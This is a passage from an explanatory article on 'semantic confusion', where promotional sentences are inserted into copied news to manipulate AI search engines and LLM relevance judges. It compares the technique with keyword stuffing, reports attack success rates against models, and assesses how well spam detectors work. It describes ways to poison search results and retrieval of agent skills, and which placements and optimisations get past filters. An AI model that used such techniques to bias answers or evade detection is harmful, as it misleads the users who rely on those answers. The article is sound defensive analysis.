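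Each test site also promoted a different brand, so the experiment did not measure what happens when several pages support the same one. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* They replaced real search results with planted ones for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and counted how often the answer recommended the attacker's choice. One page posing as an authoritative source succeeded in 14% of cases on average. Three apparently independent pages succeeded in 25%, and three that cited one another in 37%. These pages were devoted to the attacker's claim and always reached the model, so the rates are a poor guide to how often pages that blend promotion into genuine news would succeed.

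### Older models and newer tests

The commercial products in the spam experiment included versions running on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5, both released in 2024. The researchers chose the first version of each product with full search functions, so the results describe early AI search and may not hold for current products.

The attack's success rate varies too much among newer models for a simple correction. Chen, Ren and colleagues tested 13 of them and found overall success rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Among small OpenAI models, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 6.4% for GPT-5.4-nano.

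Retrieval also changes between versions. Jiang and colleagues found that ChatGPT sent several queries in every run with GPT-5.2 Instant, but in only 6% of runs with GPT-5.3 Instant and 31% with GPT-5.5 Instant. The average number of main candidate pages fell from 39 to 19, then rose to 23. The oldest version was tested on a different set of questions, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a blended page's chance of being retrieved could plausibly change with each update.

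Nobody appears to have published a replication of either experiment. The nearest follow-up is *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the original study. In spring 2026, the researchers tested ten consumer AI products, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and the Chinese assistant Doubao. They published 27 complete articles on nine public platforms rather than blending promotion with news. The articles covered an invented concept, an opinion and an invented product, and each contained distinctive phrases or figures that would show whether an answer had used its text as well as linking to it.

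During the first week, 17.5% of 1,004 answers linked to one of the articles and 7.5% contained a distinctive phrase or figure. Only three of the ten engines cited the articles about the invented product that week. From the day each of those three first cited one, 36.4% of their answers had a link, but only 4.7% contained one of the distinctive details. An answer could have used more general points from the article without being counted. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to treat a citation as proof that the promotion worked.

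The gap was much smaller in another test with ten invented topics, where 32.4% of answers had a link and 28.8% contained a distinctive detail. Because the gap varies between tests, no fixed ratio can convert the citation counts from the spam pages or the test sites into a number of changed answers.

Liu and colleagues also compared places to publish. For five little-covered topics, they placed one article on a platform that AI search engines often cite and a matching one on a platform they rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited platform appeared first every time. In the weakest case, a self-hosted WordPress site, 40 posts received no citations within a week. All 450 test sites were on the researchers' own domain. The WordPress result covers only one site and a short period, but it suggests that without the domain restriction, the engines might have found few of the test sites,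 whichever technique the sites used.

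## Comparison with keyword stuffing

Keyword stuffing makes a page look more relevant than it is, while semantic confusion makes it look more legitimate. In the most direct comparison, GPT-4o almost never accepted an unrelated passage stuffed with search terms as relevant, but it gave the highest score to about half of the relevant passages that contained an unrelated sentence. The two tests started from different passages, which weakens the contrast. Stuffing worked much better on embedding models than on GPT-4o.

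### How stuffing works and where the gains stop

Suppose the Halvern 3's promoter drops the bridge story and builds an ordinary product page that repeats "best bicycle light" thirty times. A word-matching search engine will score the page higher for those words, but each repetition adds less than the one before. With *k*₁ = 1.2 and a page of average length, as in the bridge example, a word that appears thirty times contributes 2.12 times its rarity weight, compared with 1.57 for three appearances, and the limit is 2.2. The 27 extra appearances therefore add about 0.54, roughly half of what the page would gain by using an equally rare word for the first time.

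BM25 rewards a page more for covering many search words than for repeating a few, and spammers have tried both. *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues, 2006) describes stuffing mainly as adding dozens or even hundreds of popular words unrelated to the rest of the page. Some spammers put the words in parts of the page that browsers don't display. Others ran words together, as in "freemp3", to match searches typed without spaces. Each stuffed page that Chen and colleagues collected from Google used at least ten trending search terms, and no AI search engine cited any of these pages.

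### Detection by repetition

Repetition is easy to measure. Ntoulas and colleagues hand-labelled a random sample of 17,168 English pages from Microsoft's search engine and found that 13.8% were spam. They then looked for simple properties that separated the spam from the rest.

One measure used to detect spam was how much a page shrinks when compressed. A compressor stores a repeated phrase as a short reference to its first copy, so a repetitive page shrinks more. The ratio of a page's original size to its compressed size was typically about 2.1. Of the sampled pages with a ratio of at least 4, 70% were spam.

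But few pages are that repetitive, so compressibility misses most spam. A classifier that used only this ratio found 660 of the 2,364 spam pages (28%). The published error count implies that it also wrongly flagged 364 legitimate pages.

Other tests checked for unnatural wording, since a list of search terms contains few words like "the" and "and" and puts words in unlikely orders. When Ntoulas and colleagues combined all their measurements, their best classifier found 86% of the spam and wrongly flagged 1.3% of legitimate pages.

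These figures come from pages collected in 2004, when stuffing often meant pasting in lists of words. A language model can now write fluent sentences containing the same terms, and these would probably pass several of the tests. A copied news story with three added sentences would pass nearly all of them, because almost all of its text is ordinary journalism.

Query rewriting also weakened keyword stuffing by making the words that reach the search system harder to guess. Embeddings make even a correct guess less useful.

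### Both techniques on the same models

In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) tested keyword stuffing and the insertion of unrelated text, using questions from two standard test sets and a collection of 8.8 million short MS MARCO passages. To imitate stuffing, they added either the whole question or just its main words, up to three times, to random passages or strings of random words. To test insertion, they added one or two random sentences from elsewhere in the collection to a passage that the model already rated highly for the question.

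They tested the altered passages on three types of system. Five embedding models ranked each passage against the whole collection, and four rerankers ranked it against 100 passages that BM25 had found. Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, graded each passage from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The table shows one average for the embedding models and another for the rerankers.

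| Altered passage | Embedding models: first place | Embedding models: top five | Rerankers: first place | Rerankers: top five | GPT-4o: perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage, question added once at the start | 2% | 5% | 7% | 24% | 0% |
| Random passage, question added three times | 16% | 41% | 24% | 53% | 0% |
| Random words, question added three times | 37% | 67% | 29% | 60% | 0% |
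| Relevant passage, one unrelated sentence at the start | 7% | 49% | 2% | 59% | 53% |
| Relevant passage, two unrelated sentences at the start | 3% | 29% | 1% | 41% | 56% |
| Relevant passage, one unrelated sentence at the end | 14% | 71% | 10% | 94% | 31% |

GPT-4o gave a perfect score to 53.2% of the relevant passages that began with an unrelated sentence. When Tamber and Lin added only the question's main words to unrelated text, GPT-4o gave a perfect score to at most 0.2% of the passages. Llama 3.1 8B was less consistent but also largely resisted keyword stuffing.

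The embedding models were much more susceptible to keyword stuffing. A random passage containing three repetitions of the question ranked first 16% of the time, compared with 7% for a relevant passage that began with an unrelated sentence. The stuffed passages reached the top five less often, at 41% compared with 49%, although two of the five models placed them there more often than the relevant passages.

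Repeating only the question's main words three times put a random passage first 7% of the time on average, less than half the rate for the full question. A promoter who can guess the question's topic but not its exact wording should therefore expect the lower rate.

Passages with inserted sentences had low first-place rates because Tamber and Lin added each one to a collection that still contained the original, so the altered version had to outrank it. Someone who inserts promotional text into a copied news story also has to compete with the newspaper's own page.

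For most models, keyword stuffing worked better in strings of random words than in real passages. Tamber and Lin suggest that the question has more influence on the score when no coherent text surrounds it. This fits the earlier vector example, because a genuine passage has its own subject, which moves its vector away from the question's. Genuine text therefore makes keyword stuffing less effective, although semantic confusion depends on it.

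### Position and proportion

Stuffed terms generally worked best at the start of a passage. When Tamber and Lin added the question once to a random passage, the reranker MonoT5-base placed the passage in its top five 26.6% of the time if the question came at the start and 3.7% if it came at the end. Unrelated sentences did less harm at the end, and moving one there raised the average top-five rate from 49% to 71% for embedding models and from 59% to 94% for rerankers. Both results are consistent with Parry and colleagues' finding that neural ranking models give less weight to later text.

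GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern for inserted sentences. It gave perfect scores to 53% of passages with the sentence at the start but only 31% with it at the end. Tamber and Lin don't explain the difference, but it suggests that a position that helps an advertisement get past a retriever may not help it with a language model.

The average MS MARCO passage has 3.5 sentences, so one inserted sentence makes up about a fifth of the altered text and two make up more than a third. Adding the second sentence reduced the top-five rate from 49% to 29% for embedding models. GPT-4o's rate of perfect scores rose from 53.2% to 55.7%, where one would expect a fall, though chance could easily explain a rise that small.

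Tamber and Lin also tested smaller proportions of unrelated text. They had GPT-4o write relevant passages of about 50, 100 and 200 words, then inserted one unrelated sentence at the start of each. A typical sentence would make up around 8% of the longest passages, close to the advertisement's 10% share of the bridge story. Embedding models placed the 50-word passages in the top five 53% of the time and the 200-word passages 64%. GPT-4o gave perfect scores to 93% of the shortest passages and all of the longest.

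Length was probably not the main reason for GPT-4o's high scores. The 50-word passages were slightly shorter than the collection's average, yet 93% of them received perfect scores, compared with 53% of the collection's own passages. Tamber and Lin suggest that text written to answer a question is more coherent than an excerpt from a web page. But GPT-4o was also grading its own writing, which may have raised the scores. Llama gave perfect scores to only 23% of the 200-word passages and at most about 1% of the shorter ones.

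The content of the inserted text had little effect on the ranking models. Tamber and Lin compared hateful sentences with random ones of similar length, and the embedding models placed the passages with hateful sentences in the top five slightly more often. But GPT-4o gave perfect scores to only 41% of the passages with hateful sentences, compared with 63% of those with random ones. A polite advertisement for a bicycle light would probably not lower a grade more than hate speech does.

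### Why the contrast is imperfect

Tamber and Lin's two tests differed in both the starting passage and the added text. Stuffing had to make an unrelated passage look relevant, while an inserted sentence only had to leave an already relevant passage looking relevant. A smaller test helps separate these effects. In it, Tamber and Lin added the question once at the start of passages that a model had ranked fifth or that GPT-4o had graded 2.

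| Change to the passage | BGE-large (embedding model): first place | MonoT5-large (reranker): first place | GPT-4o: perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question added to a random passage | 0.0% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Question added to a fairly relevant passage | 54.6% | 71.1% | 46.0% |
| Unrelated sentence added to a highly relevant passage | 8.7% | 0.0% | 53.2% |

When the starting passage was already fairly relevant, adding the question moved it to the top about half the time or more, even with GPT-4o, which otherwise seemed almost unaffected by stuffing. So the starting passage explains much of the difference between the two techniques, and stuffing can still work on a page about the right subject.

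The third row also measures something different from the others, because adding the question can raise a passage's grade, while adding an unrelated sentence can at best leave it unchanged. If the relevant passages started with perfect scores, as the method implies, GPT-4o gave nearly half of them lower scores after the insertion.

Even a perfect score isn't necessarily a serious mistake. Under the grading instructions, a passage gets a 3 only if it is "dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer", and a 2 if the answer may be hidden among extraneous information. A passage with one stray sentence still contains its answer, so 2 is a reasonable grade and 3 is only slightly generous. GPT-4o gave at least a 2 to 97.9% of these passages. Tamber and Lin's looser measure counts those grades as successful attacks, but most of them were right for someone who just wants an answer.

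If a user asks about the bridge, the story is a relevant passage with unrelated sentences added, so the results for sentence insertion apply. If the user asks about bicycle lights, the story is an unrelated passage with a few relevant words added. This is much closer to the stuffing test, where a random passage containing one copy of the question reached the embedding models' top five only 5% of the time. The comparison with stuffing is rough because the advertisement is longer than a question but would rarely match one exactly.

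Results for stuffing also varied widely between collections. In two collections where the searches were factual claims rather than questions, adding the claim once to a random passage made MonoT5-large rank that passage first 85% and 99% of the time. For questions from the original two test sets, the rate was under 5%. One likely reason is that an inserted claim reads as evidence about the subject, while an inserted question adds no information. BGE-large was less susceptible, at 18% in both claim collections, and Llama gave perfect scores to no more than 6% of the passages.

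The tests used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so newer models may grade such passages differently. But Tamber and Lin found that larger or more effective models were not consistently harder to mislead.

### Stuffing when the model already has the page

*GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced generative engine optimisation, tested keyword stuffing as one of nine ways to rewrite a page. Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each question, with one of them rewritten. Their main measure was the share of the answer's words credited to the rewritten page, with more weight for words near the beginning. Keyword stuffing, which added more of the question's words to the page, reduced its score from 19.3 to 17.7, while adding quotations raised it from 19.3 to 27.2.

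Keyword stuffing appeared to help slightly on a second measure, GPT-3.5's ratings of each source on qualities such as relevance and influence on the answer. The average rating rose from 19.3 to 20.2. The two measures also differed when Aggarwal and colleagues tested Perplexity, where the word count fell from 24.1 to 21.9 but the rating rose from 24.7 to 28.1. Their conclusion that keyword stuffing performs poorly therefore fits the word count better than the ratings.

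The main test always gave GPT-3.5 the page, so it left out retrieval, the stage at which keyword stuffing is supposed to help. GEO's other findings may not hold for newer systems either. In 2023, making a page more fluent and adding technical terms both increased its share of the answer's word count, but in *GEO-Bench* (2026) they barely changed how language models ranked pages. *GEO-Bench* measured rankings rather than shares of an answer, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

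### Generic and targeted stuffing

Adding a list of general terms to a document can make it harder to find with embeddings. Badhe, Chung and Tiwari (2026) tested this in *Agent Skill Security* with agent skills, like those Sun and colleagues studied. They used 177 real skills, 440 user requests and a small embedding model that returned the five closest matches. A malicious skill stuffed with generic keywords was among the five for 12.27% of requests, compared with the 31.82% they report for unaltered, harmless skills.

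Badhe and colleagues attribute this to the same dilution that affects a page with two subjects. Tamber and Lin's different results don't contradict this explanation, because they repeated the exact question, which moves the text's vector towards the question's vector.

When Badhe and colleagues used a language model to optimise the stuffed text, the rate rose to 37.73%, slightly above that of the harmless skills. They also tested a disguise somewhat like semantic confusion, making the malicious skill's description resemble those of ordinary skills in the same field. The disguised skill appeared for 25.23% of requests without optimisation and 41.36% with it. Optimisation reduced the disguise's advantage over stuffing from 13 percentage points to less than four. A library of 177 skills is tiny compared with the web, so these rates shouldn't be read as estimates for AI search engines.

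"Rewritten-query stuffing", one of the changes Chen and colleagues tried on their test websites, is a more deliberate kind of targeting. The publisher predicts the rewritten queries an engine will generate and includes them in the page. In the tests, these pages did considerably better than plain pages.

Classic keyword stuffing repeats words that people search for, or adds popular words unrelated to the page. This variant, also called keyword stuffing, adds many related phrases to a page that is already about the product. That suits BM25, which gives more weight to new words than to repeated ones. It also resembles Tamber and Lin's most successful use of stuffing, which was on passages that were already fairly relevant.

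The main weakness of keyword stuffing is that the engine's queries are hard to predict. They vary so much between runs of the same question that a page would need to cover many possible queries or rely on partial matches. A page that covers enough of them becomes difficult to distinguish from an honest product page that answers buyers' likely questions.

Researchers still test obvious and subtle promotion separately. *SCI-Defense* (2026), for example, tests dense blocks of search terms and subtle promotional prose as different attacks on product rankings. The table below compares classic keyword stuffing with semantic confusion at each stage of an AI search.

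| Stage | Classic keyword stuffing | Semantic confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filtering | Repetition and unnatural vocabulary are easy to measure | Most of the text is genuine |
| Query rewriting | Removes many of the exact matches it relies on | Matters less for questions about the news, which the host article answers |
| Word matching | Helps, but the gain soon levels off | A short segment can score fairly well for its own words |
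| Vector search | Exact questions help and generic terms can hurt | Tends to find the page for the news, not the product |
| Relevance grading by a language model | Almost always fails on an unrelated page | Often succeeds when the host article answers the question |
| Writing the answer | Mixed results in GEO's early test | A paragraph added to a shopping page put the brand in 25% of answers on average |

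## Why blended pages are hard to filter

A spam filter that gives each page a single score works badly when most of the page is genuine. Suppose a classifier rates how promotional text is from 0 to 1. It gives the news in the bridge story 0.05 and the Halvern 3 paragraph 0.95. That paragraph makes up 10% of the page, so the average is 0.14, and a filter that blocks pages above 0.5 lets the story through. Lowering the limit enough to catch it would also block ordinary stories with a slightly commercial tone, such as a report on a new shop.

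The filter could score each paragraph separately and act on the highest score, which here is 0.95. But longer pages would then be more likely to trigger a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of ordinary paragraphs and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one paragraph in about a third of 20-paragraph news stories.

### Looking for two subjects on one page

Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for a combination of subjects that rarely occurs on honest pages. Their detector uses two classifiers. One estimates the probability that a page concerns gambling or pornography, and was trained on 100,000 normal pages and 30,000 illicit ones that Baidu had labelled. The other sorts text into 14 news subjects, such as sport and finance, and was trained on 740,000 Sina News articles. The detector treats a page that scores high on both as suspicious.

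| Probability of gambling or pornography | Probability of the strongest news subject | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | any | Entirely illicit page |
| 50% to 100% | above 70% | Search-engine spam |
| 20% to 50% | above 70% | "Gray" page, aimed mainly at human visitors |
| Below 20% | above 80% | Normal page |

The 70% limit is slightly uncertain because Yang and colleagues give it as 75% when explaining how they chose it. Gray pages include film sites that also host some pornography.

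To measure precision, the share of flagged pages that really were blended, two researchers independently inspected 1,000 spam pages and 1,000 gray pages. They confirmed 989 and 978 respectively, which gives the reported 98.35%. Few of the flags were wrong, but this check couldn't measure how many blended pages the detector missed, because nobody had a complete list of them.

Precision also depends on how common the spam is. In the test on randomly chosen domains, an error rate of 11 in 1,000 implies about 870 false alarms among the 78,743 pages flagged as spam, or roughly one for every 3,600 clean pages. Spam was about twelve times rarer on the university network. If the detector misflagged clean pages at the same rate there, 2,300 to 3,200 of its 21,097 spam flags would have been wrong, depending on how many of the domains had a working page, and precision would have been 85% to 89%. The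 university's security staff acknowledged the detector's results, but Yang and colleagues report no separate precision for the network.

Spammers could also adapt by copying news on more than one subject. The 14 news probabilities add up to 100%, so copied text divided equally between two subjects might score only about 50% on each and fall below the limit. Yang and colleagues recognise that spammers might add more normal topics or cut the illicit content, but argue that this would make the promotion much less effective. Their argument is reasonable for a gambling page, which needs to attract visitors, but less convincing for AI search, where Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found that about 21 added words could be enough to get a service into most reports that drew on the page.

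The detector also does not flag pages that, like the bridge story, mix only lawful subjects. Yang and colleagues searched Google for known spam domains and opened 5,373 pages, 182 of which did not count as spam. They checked these by hand and found that all 182 also mixed unrelated texts, but only on normal subjects.

### A rebuilt version with lower precision

Chen and colleagues rebuilt this detector to collect spam pages for their test of AI search engines. They set stricter limits, requiring both probabilities to exceed 90%, but it still had the lowest precision of their five detectors.

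| Technique | Precision | Reported recall |
|---|---|---|
| Redirection | 99% | 82.5% |
| Link farm | 92% | 96.8% |
| Keyword stuffing | 89% | 100% |
| Cloaking | 87% | 94.6% |
| Semantic confusion | 77% | 95% |

The pages examined may explain part of the gap between 77% and 98.35%. Chen and colleagues looked for semantic confusion in Google's results for illegal search terms. Those results presumably include genuine reports about gambling raids or court cases, which could score high for both news and gambling without containing any advertising.

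The rebuilt classifiers also processed at most 500 tokens of a page, so they would ignore 300 tokens of the 800-token bridge story. Their 10,000-word vocabulary would almost certainly leave out an invented brand name.

The low precision also matters for the spam experiment. If the 200 semantic confusion pages in that test contained errors at the same rate, about 46 were not semantic confusion. An ordinary page would probably get through an AI search engine more easily than spam, so a few misclassified pages could account for much of semantic confusion's small lead over the other techniques.

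### Why 95% recall may not hold on the web

Recall is the share of all spam pages that a detector finds. Chen and colleagues estimated it by checking 100 pages that their detector had flagged and 100 that it had not. The first group contained 77 semantic confusion pages and the second contained 4, so recall appeared to be 77 out of 81, or 95%.

This calculation treats flagged and unflagged pages as equally common. On the web, unflagged pages vastly outnumber flagged ones, so even a small share of missed spam among them can add up to more than the detector finds. If *f* is the share of all pages that the detector flags, *p* the share of flagged pages that are spam and *m* the share of unflagged pages that are spam, then

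$$\text{recall}=\frac{p\,f}{p\,f+m\,(1-f)}$$

With *p* at 77% and *m* at 4%, recall falls quickly as flags become rarer:

| Share of pages flagged | Recall |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in the sample | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 2.4%, as on Yang and colleagues' random domains | 32% |
| 0.2%, as on the university network | 4% |

In a million pages with 2.4% flagged, for example, the detector would find 18,480 spam pages and miss 39,040.

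These lower figures aren't estimates of the detector's true recall. The 4% comes from only four pages, so the real share could easily be anywhere from 1% to 10%, and it is probably lower across the whole web than in search results. But if the detector flags 2.4% of pages, 95% recall would require that only about one unflagged page in 1,000 be spam, and a sample of 100 unflagged pages is far too small to establish that.

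### Comparing an advertisement with the rest of the site

Liao and colleagues looked for advertisements that didn't match the website as a whole. They point out that an injected advertisement can look exactly like a legitimate one for the same product, so the best clue is where it appears. For example, an advertisement for red wine is out of place on a government office's website.

They first profiled each type of institutional domain, such as .edu, using the 20 most frequent keywords in sources such as Wikipedia and search results. They then used word vectors trained on Wikipedia to measure how far common spam terms were from these keywords. "Casino" had an average cosine distance of 0.72 from the .edu keywords, above the 0.6 they required, so they searched .edu sites for it.

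A university may have good reasons to mention casinos, so the detector ran two more searches on each suspicious site, one with the term and one without. It counted the words in the addresses and snippets of the top ten results from each search and compared the two sets of counts:

$$\text{distance}=1-\frac{V_b\cdot V_g}{\lVert V_b\rVert\,\lVert V_g\rVert}$$

Here *V*<sub>b</sub> contains the word counts from the search with the suspicious term, and *V*<sub>g</sub> contains those from the general search. The detector flagged a site when the distance exceeded 0.9. On a Spring Arbor University site, the casino results were full of words such as "dealers" and "roulette" that never appeared in the general results, and the distance was 0.97. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas, offers courses in casino management. Its casino results shared words such as "education" and "university" with the rest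 of the site, and the distance was 0.14.

On a test set of 300 infected and 300 clean sites, the detector found 92% of the infections, and 0.5% of its detections were wrong. With a looser limit, it found nearly all of them, but 4.7% of its detections were wrong. In the main search of about 100,000 sites, 1.5% of detections were wrong. In 500 pages of search results that Liao and colleagues examined, the detector had caught 53 infections and missed 5, a recall of 91%. That recall covers only advertising that their 597 search terms could bring up.

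The method avoids the dilution problem because a snippet shows the words around the search term rather than the whole page. Its accuracy also depends on the spammers having chosen sites with a narrow subject and put similar text on many pages of each one.

The bridge story offers neither advantage. A newspaper covers almost everything, including bicycles, and three sentences in one article create no pattern across its site. If the promoter copies the story to a new website, that site may have no established subject to compare it with. Liao and colleagues tried a preliminary version of their detector on .com sites, using subject labels from a service that categorises websites, and 9% of its detections were wrong. Even that version used long search terms taken from spam they had already found.

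### Scoring a page window by window

Parry and colleagues tested a detector on advertising for ordinary goods, including sentences about Finlandia vodka and Honda motorcycles that they had inserted into search passages. They had no labelled examples of such insertions, so they trained the detector on extracts from news articles marked for propaganda techniques. They reasoned that propaganda and promotion use similar language, such as vague claims of wide approval.

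The classifier scored either the whole passage or short windows moving through it. The table shows the results when the promotional sentence came just after the sentence most relevant to the question.

| Source of the promotional sentence | Recall, whole passage | Recall, windows | Precision, whole passage | Precision, windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence from a rejected Wikipedia edit | 14% | 96% | 77% | 92% |
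| Written by Llama 2 to fit the passage | 20% | 45% | 82% | 85% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 to fit the passage | 23% | 49% | 85% | 86% |

Scoring the page in windows greatly improved detection of the fixed sentences, which is strong evidence that surrounding text hides promotion when a detector scores the whole page. But the detector still missed more than half of the sentences that a language model had written to fit the passage. Promoters can easily produce such sentences, so the lower detection rates for them are probably a better guide to how well the detector would work in practice.

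Half of the passages in this test contained promotion, so precision was higher than it would be in practice. The published figures imply that the window method wrongly flagged about 8% of clean passages, compared with 4% for whole-passage scoring. If only one passage in 100 contained a promotional sentence like GPT-3.5's, about 6% of the window method's flags would be correct.

False alarms would be more common in news stories, which are much longer than the test passages. If false alarms were independent between passages, the detector would wrongly flag more than half of clean stories ten times as long as a test passage. News also contains plenty of the loaded language that the classifier learned to recognise, often in quotations. Parry and colleagues' expectation that false alarms would do little harm therefore seems optimistic for full-length news.

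They used the detector to lower a passage's rank rather than block it, so a false alarm would not remove a page entirely. The new score combines relevance with the absence of promotion:

$$S(q,d)=\alpha\,S_{\text{rank}}(q,d)+(1-\alpha)\left(1-\max_{s\in d}P(\text{promotion}\mid s)\right)$$

Here *S*<sub>rank</sub> is the ranking model's original score for passage *d* and question *q*, *s* is a window in the passage, and *α* sets the balance between relevance and the penalty. The formula printed in the paper instead takes the maximum of 1 − *P*, which selects the least promotional window. A page with windows scoring 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95 for promotion would then be treated as almost free of it. This is presumably a mistake, since Parry and colleagues say the score is meant to penalise promotion.

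To test the penalty, they ranked altered passages alongside the clean originals. They measured ranking quality with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares the top ten results with human judgments of relevance. When GPT-3.5's sentences came at the end of the passages, the penalty raised monoT5's score from 0.506 to 0.606 and ColBERT's from 0.510 to 0.607. For monoT5, the highest-ranked altered passage typically fell from second or third place to seventh or eighth.

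With ColBERT and monoT5, the penalty also usually moved the first relevant result slightly lower, although the drop was mostly too small to be statistically significant. Ranking quality remained about 0.05 below its usual level. The gains may be overstated, because Parry and colleagues chose the value of *α* that gave the best ranking quality, apparently on the same 43 questions. Half of the passages in each ranking also contained promotion. In a search where few pages do, the penalty would lower fewer promotional pages but could still demote just as many good ones.

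### Looking for sentences that do not belong

A detector could also look for a break in the text, whatever the inserted sentence is about. Tamber and Lin trained two classifiers to separate ordinary passages from passages with added text. They trained one on relevant passages with random sentences inserted, the other on relevant passages with hateful sentences inserted, and both on keyword stuffing. The table shows how often each classifier wrongly flagged clean passages and how often it missed passages with random sentences.

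| Collection | Trained on random sentences: false alarms | Trained on random sentences: missed | Trained on hateful sentences: false alarms | Trained on hateful sentences: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 26.3% |
| Finance posts | 3.2% | 0.8% | 12.6% | 12.9% |
| Scientific claims | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 12.2% |
| COVID-19 research | 1.4% | 8.9% | 1.2% | 23.7% |

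The classifier trained on random sentences did well, even on most subjects it hadn't seen in training. It found more than 99% of insertions in web passages with a 1.2% false-alarm rate, which is much better than the propaganda-based classifier. Tamber and Lin emphasise the failures. If only one page in 100 had inserted text, the classifier would still produce more false alarms than correct detections.

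Performance fell when the content or setting changed. The classifier trained on hateful sentences missed about a quarter of the random insertions in web passages. It also wrongly flagged one in eight finance posts, perhaps because their informal and sometimes coarse language resembled its training examples. A detector trained on gambling advertisements could well have similar trouble with advertisements for bicycle lights.

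Random sentences are also easier to spot than an advertisement that fits its host article, like the Halvern 3 paragraph. News pages contain many legitimate breaks in the text, such as photo captions, links to other stories and invitations to subscribe. None of Tamber and Lin's collections consists of news, so their tests don't show how many of those breaks the classifier would flag.

Tamber and Lin also tried to make GPT-4o a stricter judge of relevance. They told it not to give the top score of 3 to a passage with completely unrelated content, and to give a 0 if the unrelated content was harmful. On the 2019 web questions, the share of passages with random insertions that received a 3 fell from 42.5% to 9.8%. But 89.5% still received at least a 2, which the new instructions allowed, so a search engine that accepts any page scoring 2 or more would hardly benefit.

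The stricter instructions worked much better on hateful insertions than on random sentences, reducing the share of hateful insertions that scored at least 2 from 76.9% to 16.9%. The smaller improvement for random sentences is more relevant here, because an advertisement for a bicycle light isn't hateful. The stricter instructions also made GPT-4o's scores agree less closely with human ratings, raising its average error from 0.563 to 0.637 points on the 2019 questions and from 0.461 to 0.564 on the 2020 questions.

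### Perplexity, word lists and a language-model judge

Some filters look for unnatural text by measuring perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each word easy to predict from those before it. For a text of *N* tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is also averaged over the whole text. If ordinary news has a perplexity of 20, and a tenth of the page is gibberish with a perplexity of 1,000, the page has a perplexity of only about 30. Fluent advertising copy would barely change the page's perplexity.

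*GEO-Bench* compares three filters, based on perplexity, keywords and a language model's judgment. The researchers edited 729 descriptions, mostly of products, to make language models rank them higher. The keyword filter flagged any description containing one of 24 words or 54 phrases, such as "best" or "top choice". The language model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged whether a description contained material meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. The researchers set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 6% of the original descriptions, about the same as the keyword filter.

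The table shows five of the 15 methods. A rank gain of 1 means an item moved from last place to first. The last two columns show how much of the gain remained after a filter replaced every edit it flagged with the original text.

| Method | Perplexity compared with original | Flagged by word list | Flagged by judge | Rank gain | Left after word list | Left after judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
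| StealthRank (optimised string of tokens) | 4.32 times | 54% | 100% | 0.031 | none | none |
| Repeated search for persuasive text, using Qwen | 0.75 times | 43% | 22% | 0.177 | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| General improvement of the text | 0.43 times | 74% | 31% | 0.125 | 0.015 | 0.108 |
| Added statistics | 0.83 times | 19% | 74% | 0.090 | 0.071 | 0.021 |
| More authoritative tone | 0.86 times | 31% | 10% | 0.083 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

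High perplexity revealed only the methods that produced strange text, and those barely improved an item's rank. The four fluent methods in the table all made descriptions more predictable than the originals, so a perplexity filter would miss them.

The judge did better on a common summary measure, scoring a random description edited for general improvement above a random original 91% of the time. But at a threshold that kept false alarms to 6%, it caught only 31% of these edits, mostly ones that hadn't helped the product. More than 90% of the edits that moved a product to first place went undetected.

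The word list and the judge caught different methods, so using both helped. A combined filter that wrongly flagged about 10% of originals reduced the gain to 0.015 for general improvement and 0.022 for added statistics, but the persuasive text found by repeated search kept a gain of 0.081. None of the methods was designed to evade the judge, so a promoter who tried to evade it might do better.

Such filters can also flag genuine news that contains no advertisement. In four collections of product descriptions, the word list flagged between 0% and 4% of the original texts. In the fifth collection, which includes news, debates and web pages, it flagged 12 of 60 (20%). That sample is small, but the list includes "first", "must" and "leading", so it would flag even an ordinary report that the council must repair the bridge. Few full-length news stories avoid every word on the list.

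The judge's threshold did not transfer reliably between collections either. When the researchers set it to flag 5% of originals in four collections and applied it to the remaining one, the judge flagged 43% of the originals in one set of 30 products. A search engine would probably need different thresholds for different kinds of page, and it would have to classify each page correctly first.

These tests are only indirect evidence about semantic confusion. The edits changed short descriptions of the thing being ranked, whereas a blended page adds a few sentences to a long article about something else. A judge given the whole article might detect the change of subject, or it might classify the page as mainly informative.

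### Lawful promotion in ordinary news

A filter can learn to flag the words common in gambling spam, but lawful promotion has no such telltale words, and genuine news stories often name products and quote companies. A genuine report on the bridge might quote a shop owner who says that sales of bicycle lights have doubled and that one model outlasts the rest. The inserted paragraph could make the same claim in the same words. The two differ in who wrote the claim, whether anyone paid for it and whether readers know, and a filter may find none of that in the text.

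Labelled advertising also makes filtering harder. A newspaper can lawfully show an advertisement for a bicycle light beside the same report. If a crawler reduces the page to plain text, it may drop the label or separate it from the advertisement. The newspaper's page could then look much like the promoter's altered copy, and a filter strict enough to catch the copy might also block the original.

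For copied stories, the original article could be a much better clue than any list of words. A search engine that has indexed the newspaper's page could compare the two versions and find that the copy differs only by three sentences about a bicycle light. None of the detectors discussed here makes that comparison. Comparing versions wouldn't catch a paid paragraph in the original article, and rewording the copied text could defeat it. It might also flag legitimate republishers that add their own notes, though these would be easier to recognise than a paid sentence that has no original for comparison.

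## Defences applied when the answer is written

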